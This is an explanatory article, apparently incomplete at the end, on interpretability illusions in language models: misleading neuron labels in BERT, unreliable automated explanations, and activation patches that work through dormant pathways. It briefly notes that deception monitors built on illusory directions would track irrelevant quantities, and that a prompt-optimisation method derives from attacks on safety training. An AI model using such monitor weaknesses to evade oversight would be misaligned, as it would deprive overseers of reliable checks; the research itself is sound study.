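# Interpretability illusions: when optimised neurons and directions misrepresent how a language model works

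## What is an interpretability illusion?

Researchers often explain a language model by naming the human concept that a part of it, such as a single neuron or a direction in its internal state, seems to represent. An interpretability illusion occurs when evidence suggests that a neuron or direction carries a concept, but the model's computation does not use it that way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 questions posted on Quora by how strongly each activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top questions were about the meaning of songs. When the sentences came from Wikipedia, the top ones described events with specific dates, such as a stadium announcement of 16 June 2006, and when they came from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

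Each ranking was correct, and any one of them alone would have supported a simple label for the neuron. The mistake would have been to infer how the model works from a visible pattern. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, rather than only predicting the model's outputs.

The definition depends on the phrase "does not use it that way", which is hard to make precise. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied the term to directions found by an optimiser. They conceded that calling an explanation illusory requires some notion of the true explanation, which is difficult to define.

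The question matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests of behaviour cover a finite set of prompts and do not show which mechanism produced the answers, so researchers who worry about deception in AI systems would like to inspect the mechanism itself. A monitor built on an illusory direction would track a quantity that plays no part in the behaviour.

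### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. Most current assistants are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Much of the work on illusions uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. Its residual vector has 768 numbers, and each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

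An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to each position up to the current one, mixes what those positions hold according to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector *h* by a matrix that expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function σ to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to 768:

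MLP(h) = W_out σ(W_in h + b_in) + b_out

The b terms are learned constants. Ignoring a rescaling step, the residual stream after any layer is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far.

An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the model computes for a given input, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. A direction is a vector *v* of length one in the same space, generally a weighted mix of many neurons. The projection of the activation onto the direction, v·act, measures how much of the direction the activation contains. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. A neuron is the special case in which *v* has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

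### Why researchers look for directions

In large language models, neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can use these directions to represent more concepts, but when one concept is present, the others then appear to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, so that two of them rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition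 in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Four or five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so neurons in such a network have to be polysemantic.

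It is less certain whether large models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the obvious alternative. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a version in which an activation *h* is a constant vector *b* plus a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each multiplied by a strength. Reading the strength of a concept with direction *v* then means computing (*h* − *b*)·*v*, and setting it to a new value means adding the right multiple of *v*.

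Elhage and colleagues give one reason to expect linear representations: each layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed in a simplified model of language that next-token training and the built-in bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2, a full-sized language model. The evidence supports the weak form of the hypothesis, which holds that some concepts are directions. Barez and colleagues list a good number of counterexamples to the strong form, which holds that all concepts are, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

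A researcher can examine 3,072 neurons one at a time, but can't do the same with directions in that space, because they form a continuum. The researcher has to search for a direction, and the search needs some criterion of success.

### Activation patching

The criterion usually comes from an experiment on the model, such as activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers want to know which part of the model supplies the city. As Makelov and colleagues describe the method, researchers first run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activation of one part, such as the output of an attention head. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, replace that part's activation with the stored one, and let the rest of the model run as usual. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the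 part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

This version copies the entire activation, with nothing learned, and it is whole-state patching. To test a single direction, one copies only the projection onto *v* and leaves the rest of the vector alone. With act_A for the stored activation (Eiffel Tower) and act_B for the one that receives the patch (Colosseum), the new activation is:

act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

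The number in brackets is the difference between the two projections. Adding that multiple of *v* to act_B gives the patched vector the same projection onto *v* as act_A and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

A network from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula and is small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first is 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and the second is 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network answers yes when the two neurons sum to more than 1.8.

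Suppose we want to know whether this network represents the first input as a separate quantity. Let A be the input (1, 1), with activation (0.60, 1.28), and let B be (0, 1), with activation (−0.34, 0.94). The network outputs "no" on B. If some direction carries the first input, then patching the activation along that direction from A into B should effectively change B to (1, 1), and the output should become "yes".

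Patching along the first neuron, v = (1, 0), gives the activation (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the answer stays no. The direction v = (0.94, 0.34) mixes both neurons. The projection of act_A onto it is 1 and that of act_B is 0, so the patched activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the answer flips to yes, because the first input is spread across both neurons and this direction captures it.

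The failed patch produces the activation (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four possible inputs produces. Patching along one direction can therefore push a network into a state that it never reaches without patching.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests, run over many pairs, in which the patched output matches the hypothesis's prediction. The small network allows sixteen combinations of A and B. Patching along (0.94, 0.34) gives the predicted answer in all sixteen. Patching the first neuron gives it in fifteen, even though that neuron is the wrong unit. A patch that did nothing would match in twelve, because in those the predicted answer is the same as the unpatched one. An interchange accuracy therefore means little without the score of a patch that does nothing.

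### Training a direction

The angle is known in advance in the small network but not in a language model, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it by gradient descent. The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as "the first input", and chooses where in the model to look. Each training example is a pair of inputs, a base that receives the patch and a source that supplies it. The researcher runs the small program on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source, to get the output the model should produce if the hypothesis is right.

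DAS then trains a rotation of the activation space. It rotates the source and base activations, copies one or more of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the model. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's patched output and the program's output, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. Training changes only the rotation, not the model's weights. When DAS copies a single coordinate, it learns one direction *v*, and the intervention is exactly the formula above.

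DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to say whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. They then tested whether the network computes each pair's equality as an intermediate step. On the training pairs, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search.

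But the loss depends only on the model's outputs, so any direction whose patch produces the right answer scores well, whether or not the model relies on that direction when it runs unpatched.

### The indirect object task

The standard test case for these methods in a real language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people, repeats one of them, and breaks off where the other name should come. Makelov and colleagues work with pairs like this one:

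- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer is "Mary" both times, and only the order of the names differs. GPT-2 small does this task well, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Some heads late in the model copy a name to the output. Earlier heads influence which name these heads copy, mostly through a signal about whether to avoid the first name or the second.

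In the first sentence of the pair, the repeated name, John, comes second, so the position signal is to avoid the second name. Patching a direction that carries this signal into the second sentence, where the second name is Mary, should make the model wrongly answer "John". To search for such a direction with DAS, Makelov and colleagues trained on several hundred pairs, half with the same two names in both sentences and half with four different names. They rewarded the name that would be correct if the position signal had come from the source sentence, then tested the direction on names, objects, places and a sentence template absent from training.

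Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for one answer minus its score for another. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. This is a more lenient test than completing the sentence correctly, because a third word may outscore both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also tests GPT-2 small on this task, reports 79.7% correct completions.

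The logit difference can show effects that interchange accuracy misses. If a patch halves it, from 3.5 to 1.75, the odds fall from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but the model still gives the same answer, so interchange accuracy does not reflect the change. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size from a single component is substantial, because several heads contribute to the position signal. They report the fraction of the original logit difference that a patch removes. 0% means no effect on average, and anything above 100% means that the average preference has reversed.

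### What researchers select

Neuron 221 looked like a detector of song titles because a researcher who looked only at the top of the Quora ranking was selecting the examples. Other methods select directions, dictionaries or weights. DAS selects the direction *v* that best produces the desired output. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, selects the whole dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few entries, and researchers label the entries afterwards. Developers can also select the model's weights by training it under constraints that limit how many of its parts can act at once. A readable part of such a model may really perform the computation it appears to, but this alone does not show that ordinary models work the same way.

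In each of these cases, the object was selected for looking interpretable, or for something close to it, so the fact that it looks interpretable is weak evidence of how the model works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the labels automated tools give to dictionary entries can score highly even on random structure.

### Correlation and effect

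Correlation with a concept and causal effect on the output are separate properties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer, because some other concept in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse, this shows a causal effect under the conditions of the test, but the model may normally refuse by a different route.

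Makelov and colleagues explain that a patch along a direction *v* succeeds only if two conditions hold. The two prompts must have different projections onto *v*, or the patch changes almost nothing, and moving the activation along *v* must be able to change the output. A faithful explanation also needs the correlation and the effect to come from the same mechanism. A direction can pass the patching test without meeting this requirement, because *v* is a mixture and can take its correlation from one component and its effect from another, unrelated one. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, where the patch works by activating a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally.

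## Why can a neuron's strongest examples suggest the wrong meaning?

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to run a large collection of text through the model, read the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and name what they have in common. But these examples come only from the corpus the researcher chose, and only from the top of the neuron's activation range on that corpus. A label can fit all of them and still be wrong for text outside the corpus, or for text that activates the neuron at ordinary levels.

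### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT and at first seemed to find them. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base, a standard version of the model, without training it further. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker token to each sentence, and its last layer computes 768 numbers for that token. The researchers treated each number as one neuron's activation for the whole sentence.

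But the obvious label for neuron 221 was song titles, dated events or people pulling out objects, depending on the corpus. To see whether this was typical, the researchers picked neurons at random and showed annotators the top ten sentences for each. They did the same for random directions in the 768-dimensional space and added sets of ten random sentences as a control. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which corpus it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a structural property such as length, and had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

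| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the model. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

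### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested three explanations and found some support for each. One is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus from its activation alone with high accuracy. The top ten sentences from Quora and the top ten from the novels therefore lie in different parts of the space, even when their projections onto the neuron are similar.

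This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why they exist. The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak German, but that isn't what "north" means, and people in Scotland's northernmost villages don't speak German.

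Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether these patterns come from clusters of similar sentences in the corpus. They compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), and the researchers concluded that the patterns arise mainly from clusters. But both figures are very low on a scale that runs to 1, so the evidence that clustering is the main cause is weaker than their conclusion implies.

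A few odd sentences do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others, and even when they removed the furthest 10%. Those outliers did appear often among the strongest examples. The furthest 1% supplied 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

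The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed in how readily they reported patterns, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

From these results, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a model might store a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever one starts in the space.
- A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
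- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction at all.

A neuron's ten strongest sentences are not enough to establish whether it encodes a global concept. Even if it does, those sentences may happen to share something else.

Looking at a neuron's whole range of activations works better than looking only at its strongest examples. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, though this is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if trends in different corpora were unrelated (the product of the four separate rates). BERT seems to have some global directions, but most trends that hold in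 one corpus fail in at least one of the others.

The experiment covered one model, mainly its last layer, with only an informal look at layers 2 and 7, and the annotated samples were small. The neurons it tested were coordinates of BERT's output vector. There is more reason to expect neurons inside an MLP layer to line up with single concepts, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron's value separately, so they might have compared more favourably with random directions.

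Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some neurons may escape the illusion. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, whose output weights match one particular token, so each neuron helps to predict its token whatever the context. They drew their prompts from the Pile, a collection of code, books, academic writing and other text, and every set of top prompts they analysed came from at least two of its parts. Both choices help, but they acknowledge that they looked only at maximal activations. Even with a mixed corpus, this method will not reveal that a neuron peaks in one kind of text and does something else at lower activations.

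### Letting a language model write the label

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. It then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

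The method depends on strong examples both to describe neurons and to score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the top 20 of 50,000 excerpts because these worked better than random ones. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text is also a poor basis for scoring, and the researchers reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts.

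Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar text, since they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that score well. They had GPT-4 describe a random direction, adjusted the direction by gradient descent so that its activations matched the predictions better, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons there. The search selected these directions for their scores, so it would tend to produce high scores whether or not the model uses them, though directions may well be better units than neurons.

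*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. If a description is right, the neuron should activate on text that fits it and on nothing else. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the fitting words, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

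These descriptions still had an average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, of 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. But GPT-4's own score did not indicate which descriptions were accurate. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 scores lay in the narrow range above 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt can expose the mistake, and only if it happens to contain "2001". If a fraction *p* of all excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is:

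1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 0.5%, so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

The descriptions did even worse on Huang and colleagues' other test, which was causal. If some neurons carry the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They patched groups of neurons in this way on tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming capitals. They chose each group by the score of the relevant descriptions, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words.

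On most tasks, the groups chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they had more effect. The groups chosen by how well their neurons tracked the words had far more effect throughout, and in the first layer the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So there were neurons that mattered, but the descriptions did not identify them. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that describing neurons one by one is the wrong approach even when the descriptions are accurate.

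### Inputs built to maximise a neuron

A corpus may not contain the text that a neuron responds to most. Researchers who study image models have long avoided this problem by using gradient ascent to adjust an image's pixels until the image maximises the neuron's activation. Text is harder to optimise this way because it consists of separate tokens, which can be swapped but not adjusted slightly.

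Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method that attackers use to find prompts that break a model's safety training. It looks for a prompt *t* that maximises:

f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation, and the cross-entropy is high when the language model assigns the text a low probability. The constant λ sets how much fluency counts. Without the cross-entropy penalty, the search would end in gibberish. The algorithm keeps eight prompts of twelve tokens, each with its own λ. In each of 300 rounds, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, and keeps the best variant for each λ.

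Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". A search for constructed prompts that activate it strongly revealed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which a corpus is unlikely to contain. At equal fluency, the constructed prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

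The strongest prompts, which produced activations of about 10, suggest that the neuron is for introducing examples, but this description is accurate only for activations above 5. Below that, many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron, and someone who looked only at the strongest prompts would miss them. Thompson and colleagues themselves caution that the method can mislead when the strongest prompts are unrepresentative. The search can also stop too early. In 60 runs on this neuron from different starting points, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

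They also applied the method to 50 random directions at each of seven layers, and it found prompts with much larger projections onto those directions than random text had. As with BERT's top sentences, finding an input that strongly activates a direction therefore does not show that the model uses that direction as a unit.

Later work has improved the search. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for fluent inputs that activate a chosen dictionary entry. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) start from several independent groups of prompts so that the search is less likely to get stuck, and they outperform earlier methods on entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They argue that constructed inputs, unlike corpus examples, demonstrably cause the activation, and that construction can separate features that happen to occur together in the corpus. Both points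 are right, but a better optimiser gives a more extreme input, and how the neuron behaves on ordinary text remains an open question.

A neuron's strongest examples can leave out most of what it does. *Linear explanations for individual neurons* reports an experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in which the researchers removed one neuron at a time and measured the change in performance. They had to consider a large fraction of a neuron's inputs, not only the strongest, to account for most of its effect. The same may not be true of language models.

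### How researchers score explanations now

Most current work explains the entries of sparse autoencoder dictionaries, called features, and does so at a growing scale. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

The most direct remedy for a misleading set of ten strongest examples is to sample examples from across the activation range, and some studies now do this. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's active examples into four bands by activation strength and takes five from each. But *ScopeSAE* (2026) still has a language model judge features by their top-activating contexts.

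But the scoring has to use the extra information. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the strong and medium activations. Both explanations give the same inputs as activating the feature, so yes-or-no scoring can hardly tell them apart. Scoring by strength rated the correct explanation higher 42 percentage points more often than yes-or-no scoring did, with credit for ties.

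Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several corpora. When van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, they found that features' scores were unreliable across corpora. They used four methods to score features of two language models on the Pile, C4 (a collection of general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. They then estimated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. Across the corpora, this share ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor.

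Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for computer code ought to score differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are similar enough that specialisation is an unlikely explanation. When features were scored with the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, the ten best on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. With three of the four methods, even a new random draw of examples from the same corpus gave an overlap near or below chance. Average scores hardly changed, so reporting only averages hides the problem. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single run may be choosing mostly by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws before relying on it.

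A high score may not depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation and an excerpt with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the excerpts that should get a "no" usually had more marks than those that should get a "yes". A rule that only counted marks, given how many the "no" excerpts carried, was right 96.9% of the time with both answers weighted equally, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanation.

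When Chen removed the difference in marks, the accuracy of a Llama model that had done some of the scoring barely changed, which suggests that it hadn't relied on that difference. On fresh excerpts without such clues, another model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the feature's own explanation and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's. So explanations do carry information, but a score means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores them. Chen also cites findings that features from networks with random weights score close to those from trained ones.

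None of these improvements tests whether a feature affects the model's output, but causal scoring does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists it as one of four main approaches. In the version that *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses, researchers amplify a feature while the model writes, and a second language model judges how well the description matches the change in the text. This could catch the descriptions that failed Huang and colleagues' causal test. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that, unlike scoring by explanation, such methods don't yet scale to millions of features.

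Causal scoring also has a version of the original problem, because it measures a feature's effect at an unusual setting. To amplify a feature, *SAEExplainer* holds it at a high constant value, calibrated by how far the model's output probabilities shift. The calibration limits the distortion, but the measured effect may still differ from the feature's effect when the model reads ordinary text.

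## How can an optimised direction create an effect the model does not normally produce?

Like amplifying a feature, patching along one direction can leave the model in a state it never reaches by itself, even though every value the patch inserts comes from the model's own run on a real input. The patch can then change the answer through a pathway the model never otherwise uses. Makelov and colleagues worked out how this happens.

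### Two directions that do nothing alone

A successful patch needs a direction that both varies between the inputs and can influence the output. Activations vary from input to input along a *disconnected* direction, but changing them along it has no effect on the output. Changing the activation along a *dormant* direction would affect the output, but all the inputs under study have nearly the same projection onto it.

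Dormancy is formally defined relative to a set of inputs. A direction is dormant if replacing its projection on one input with its projection on another input from the set almost always leaves the model's output roughly unchanged, but some value outside the range of those projections changes the output substantially. A direction that is dormant on sentences about Mary and John may therefore be active on computer code.

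Patching along either kind of direction alone achieves nothing. A patch along a disconnected direction *d* changes the activation in a way that cannot reach the output, and a patch along a dormant direction *m* overwrites a value with almost the same value. Now suppose that *d* and *m* each have length one and are at right angles, and combine them:

v = (d + m) / √2

Let A be the input that supplies the patch and B the one that receives it. Their activations have the same projection onto *m*, so any difference in their projections onto *v* comes from *d*. Write Δ for that difference, d·act_A − d·act_B. The difference along *v* is then Δ/√2, and the patched activation is:

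act_B + (Δ/√2) v = act_B + (Δ/2) d + (Δ/2) m

The term in *d* has no effect on the output. The term in *m* adds a shift that is absent from both runs and can change the output. The shift's size and sign come from a difference along *d*, which the model computes but does not use. If *m* points the right way, the model answers as though the concept itself had changed.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that *d* is the horizontal axis and *m* the vertical one, with act_A at (−1, 0) and act_B at (1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal (1, 1) gives (0, −1). Both original activations lie on the horizontal axis, and moving along it doesn't change the output. Patching moves the activation to a point on the vertical axis that no input in the set reaches.

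The weights in the mixture need not be equal, but equal weights give the strongest patch. For a general mixture v = d cos α + m sin α, the two inputs differ along *v* by Δ cos α, and a fraction sin α of the resulting movement goes along *m*. The push along *m* is therefore:

Δ cos α sin α = (Δ/2) sin 2α

The push is largest when α is 45 degrees, where it equals Δ/2. It falls to 0.17Δ at 10 or 80 degrees, because a mixture that is nearly all *d* hardly moves the activation along *m*, and one that is nearly all *m* picks up little difference between the inputs. The proof takes *d* and *m* as given and assumes that the projection onto *m* is exactly constant across the inputs. In a real model the projection varies a little, so an optimiser should find roughly equal weights for *d* and *m*.

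### The toy network

Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons in which this effect can be worked out by hand. It multiplies its input *x* by (1, 0, 1), so the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of the hidden values weighted by (0, 2, 1), which is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network returns its input.

The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant because its activation is 0 for every input. The third carries the input to the output. The table shows the effect of inserting different parts of the activation for x′ = 5 into a run on x = 1.

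| Part copied from x′ = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

For the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the unpatched activations (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Patching the third neuron, the true carrier, produces the same output. But here the third neuron keeps its unpatched value of 1, and the other 4 comes from the second neuron, which is 0 in every normal run. A researcher who saw only the outputs could not distinguish the two patches.

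The match is exact only because the dormant neuron has an output weight of 2, which makes up for the halving in the formula. With a weight of 1, the same patch would give 3.

Copying the first and second neurons together has no effect, even though the plane they span contains the direction that produces the effect. Patching the whole plane gives each neuron its own value from the other run, so the second neuron stays at 0. The effect appears only when the patch copies the combination of the two neurons' values along that direction, without also copying each value separately.

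The toy network alone does not show which route is the real one. Makelov and colleagues point out that a suitable rotation of the hidden layer makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the axis that carries the input, while the other two axes become one disconnected direction and one dormant direction. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with other components. Makelov and colleagues treat components as separate units because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work.

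### Why MLP layers have room for it

In a transformer, the natural place to look for disconnected directions is inside an MLP layer, after the non-linear function. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons there affect the rest of the model only through the matrix W_out, which maps them to 768 dimensions and so must send many directions to zero. For example, if two neurons had identical output weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the layer's output unchanged.

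The *null space* of W_out is the set of all vectors *n* for which W_out n = 0. It has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The *row space* is the set of all vectors perpendicular to the null space, and it has the remaining dimensions, at most 768. Any direction in the layer is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part, and only the row-space part can affect the output.

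The null space contains plenty of information. Each neuron computes a function of the residual vector, so when the residual stream carries a concept, the neurons' values usually vary with it, in the null space as well as the row space. The layer may still play no role in using the concept, because a signal can pass from an earlier attention head to a later one through the residual stream without going through the MLP layers in between.

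### The indirect object circuit

Makelov and colleagues needed a task in which one component clearly passes a signal to another, with an MLP layer between them. The indirect object task suited them because the attention heads that Wang and colleagues mapped work in three steps. At the repeated name, some heads detect that it has occurred before. At the last word, four *S-inhibition* heads (S for the subject, the repeated name) in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, collect this information and add the position signal to the residual stream. Three *name mover* heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the names and copy one to the output. On average, they give 59% of their attention to the correct name.

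Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the model's score for the correct name, and backup heads that begin to copy names only after the researchers disable the regular name movers. So the model contains routes that have little effect in normal runs but become active under intervention.

The layer 8 MLP comes between the last S-inhibition heads and the first name movers. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP layers closely. In early checks, the model could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first, but it still did the task well when they removed any single one of those layers. The second result is good evidence that the model can do the task without the layer 8 MLP, but weaker evidence that the layer contributes nothing, since other layers might compensate when it is removed.

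### The direction in layer 8

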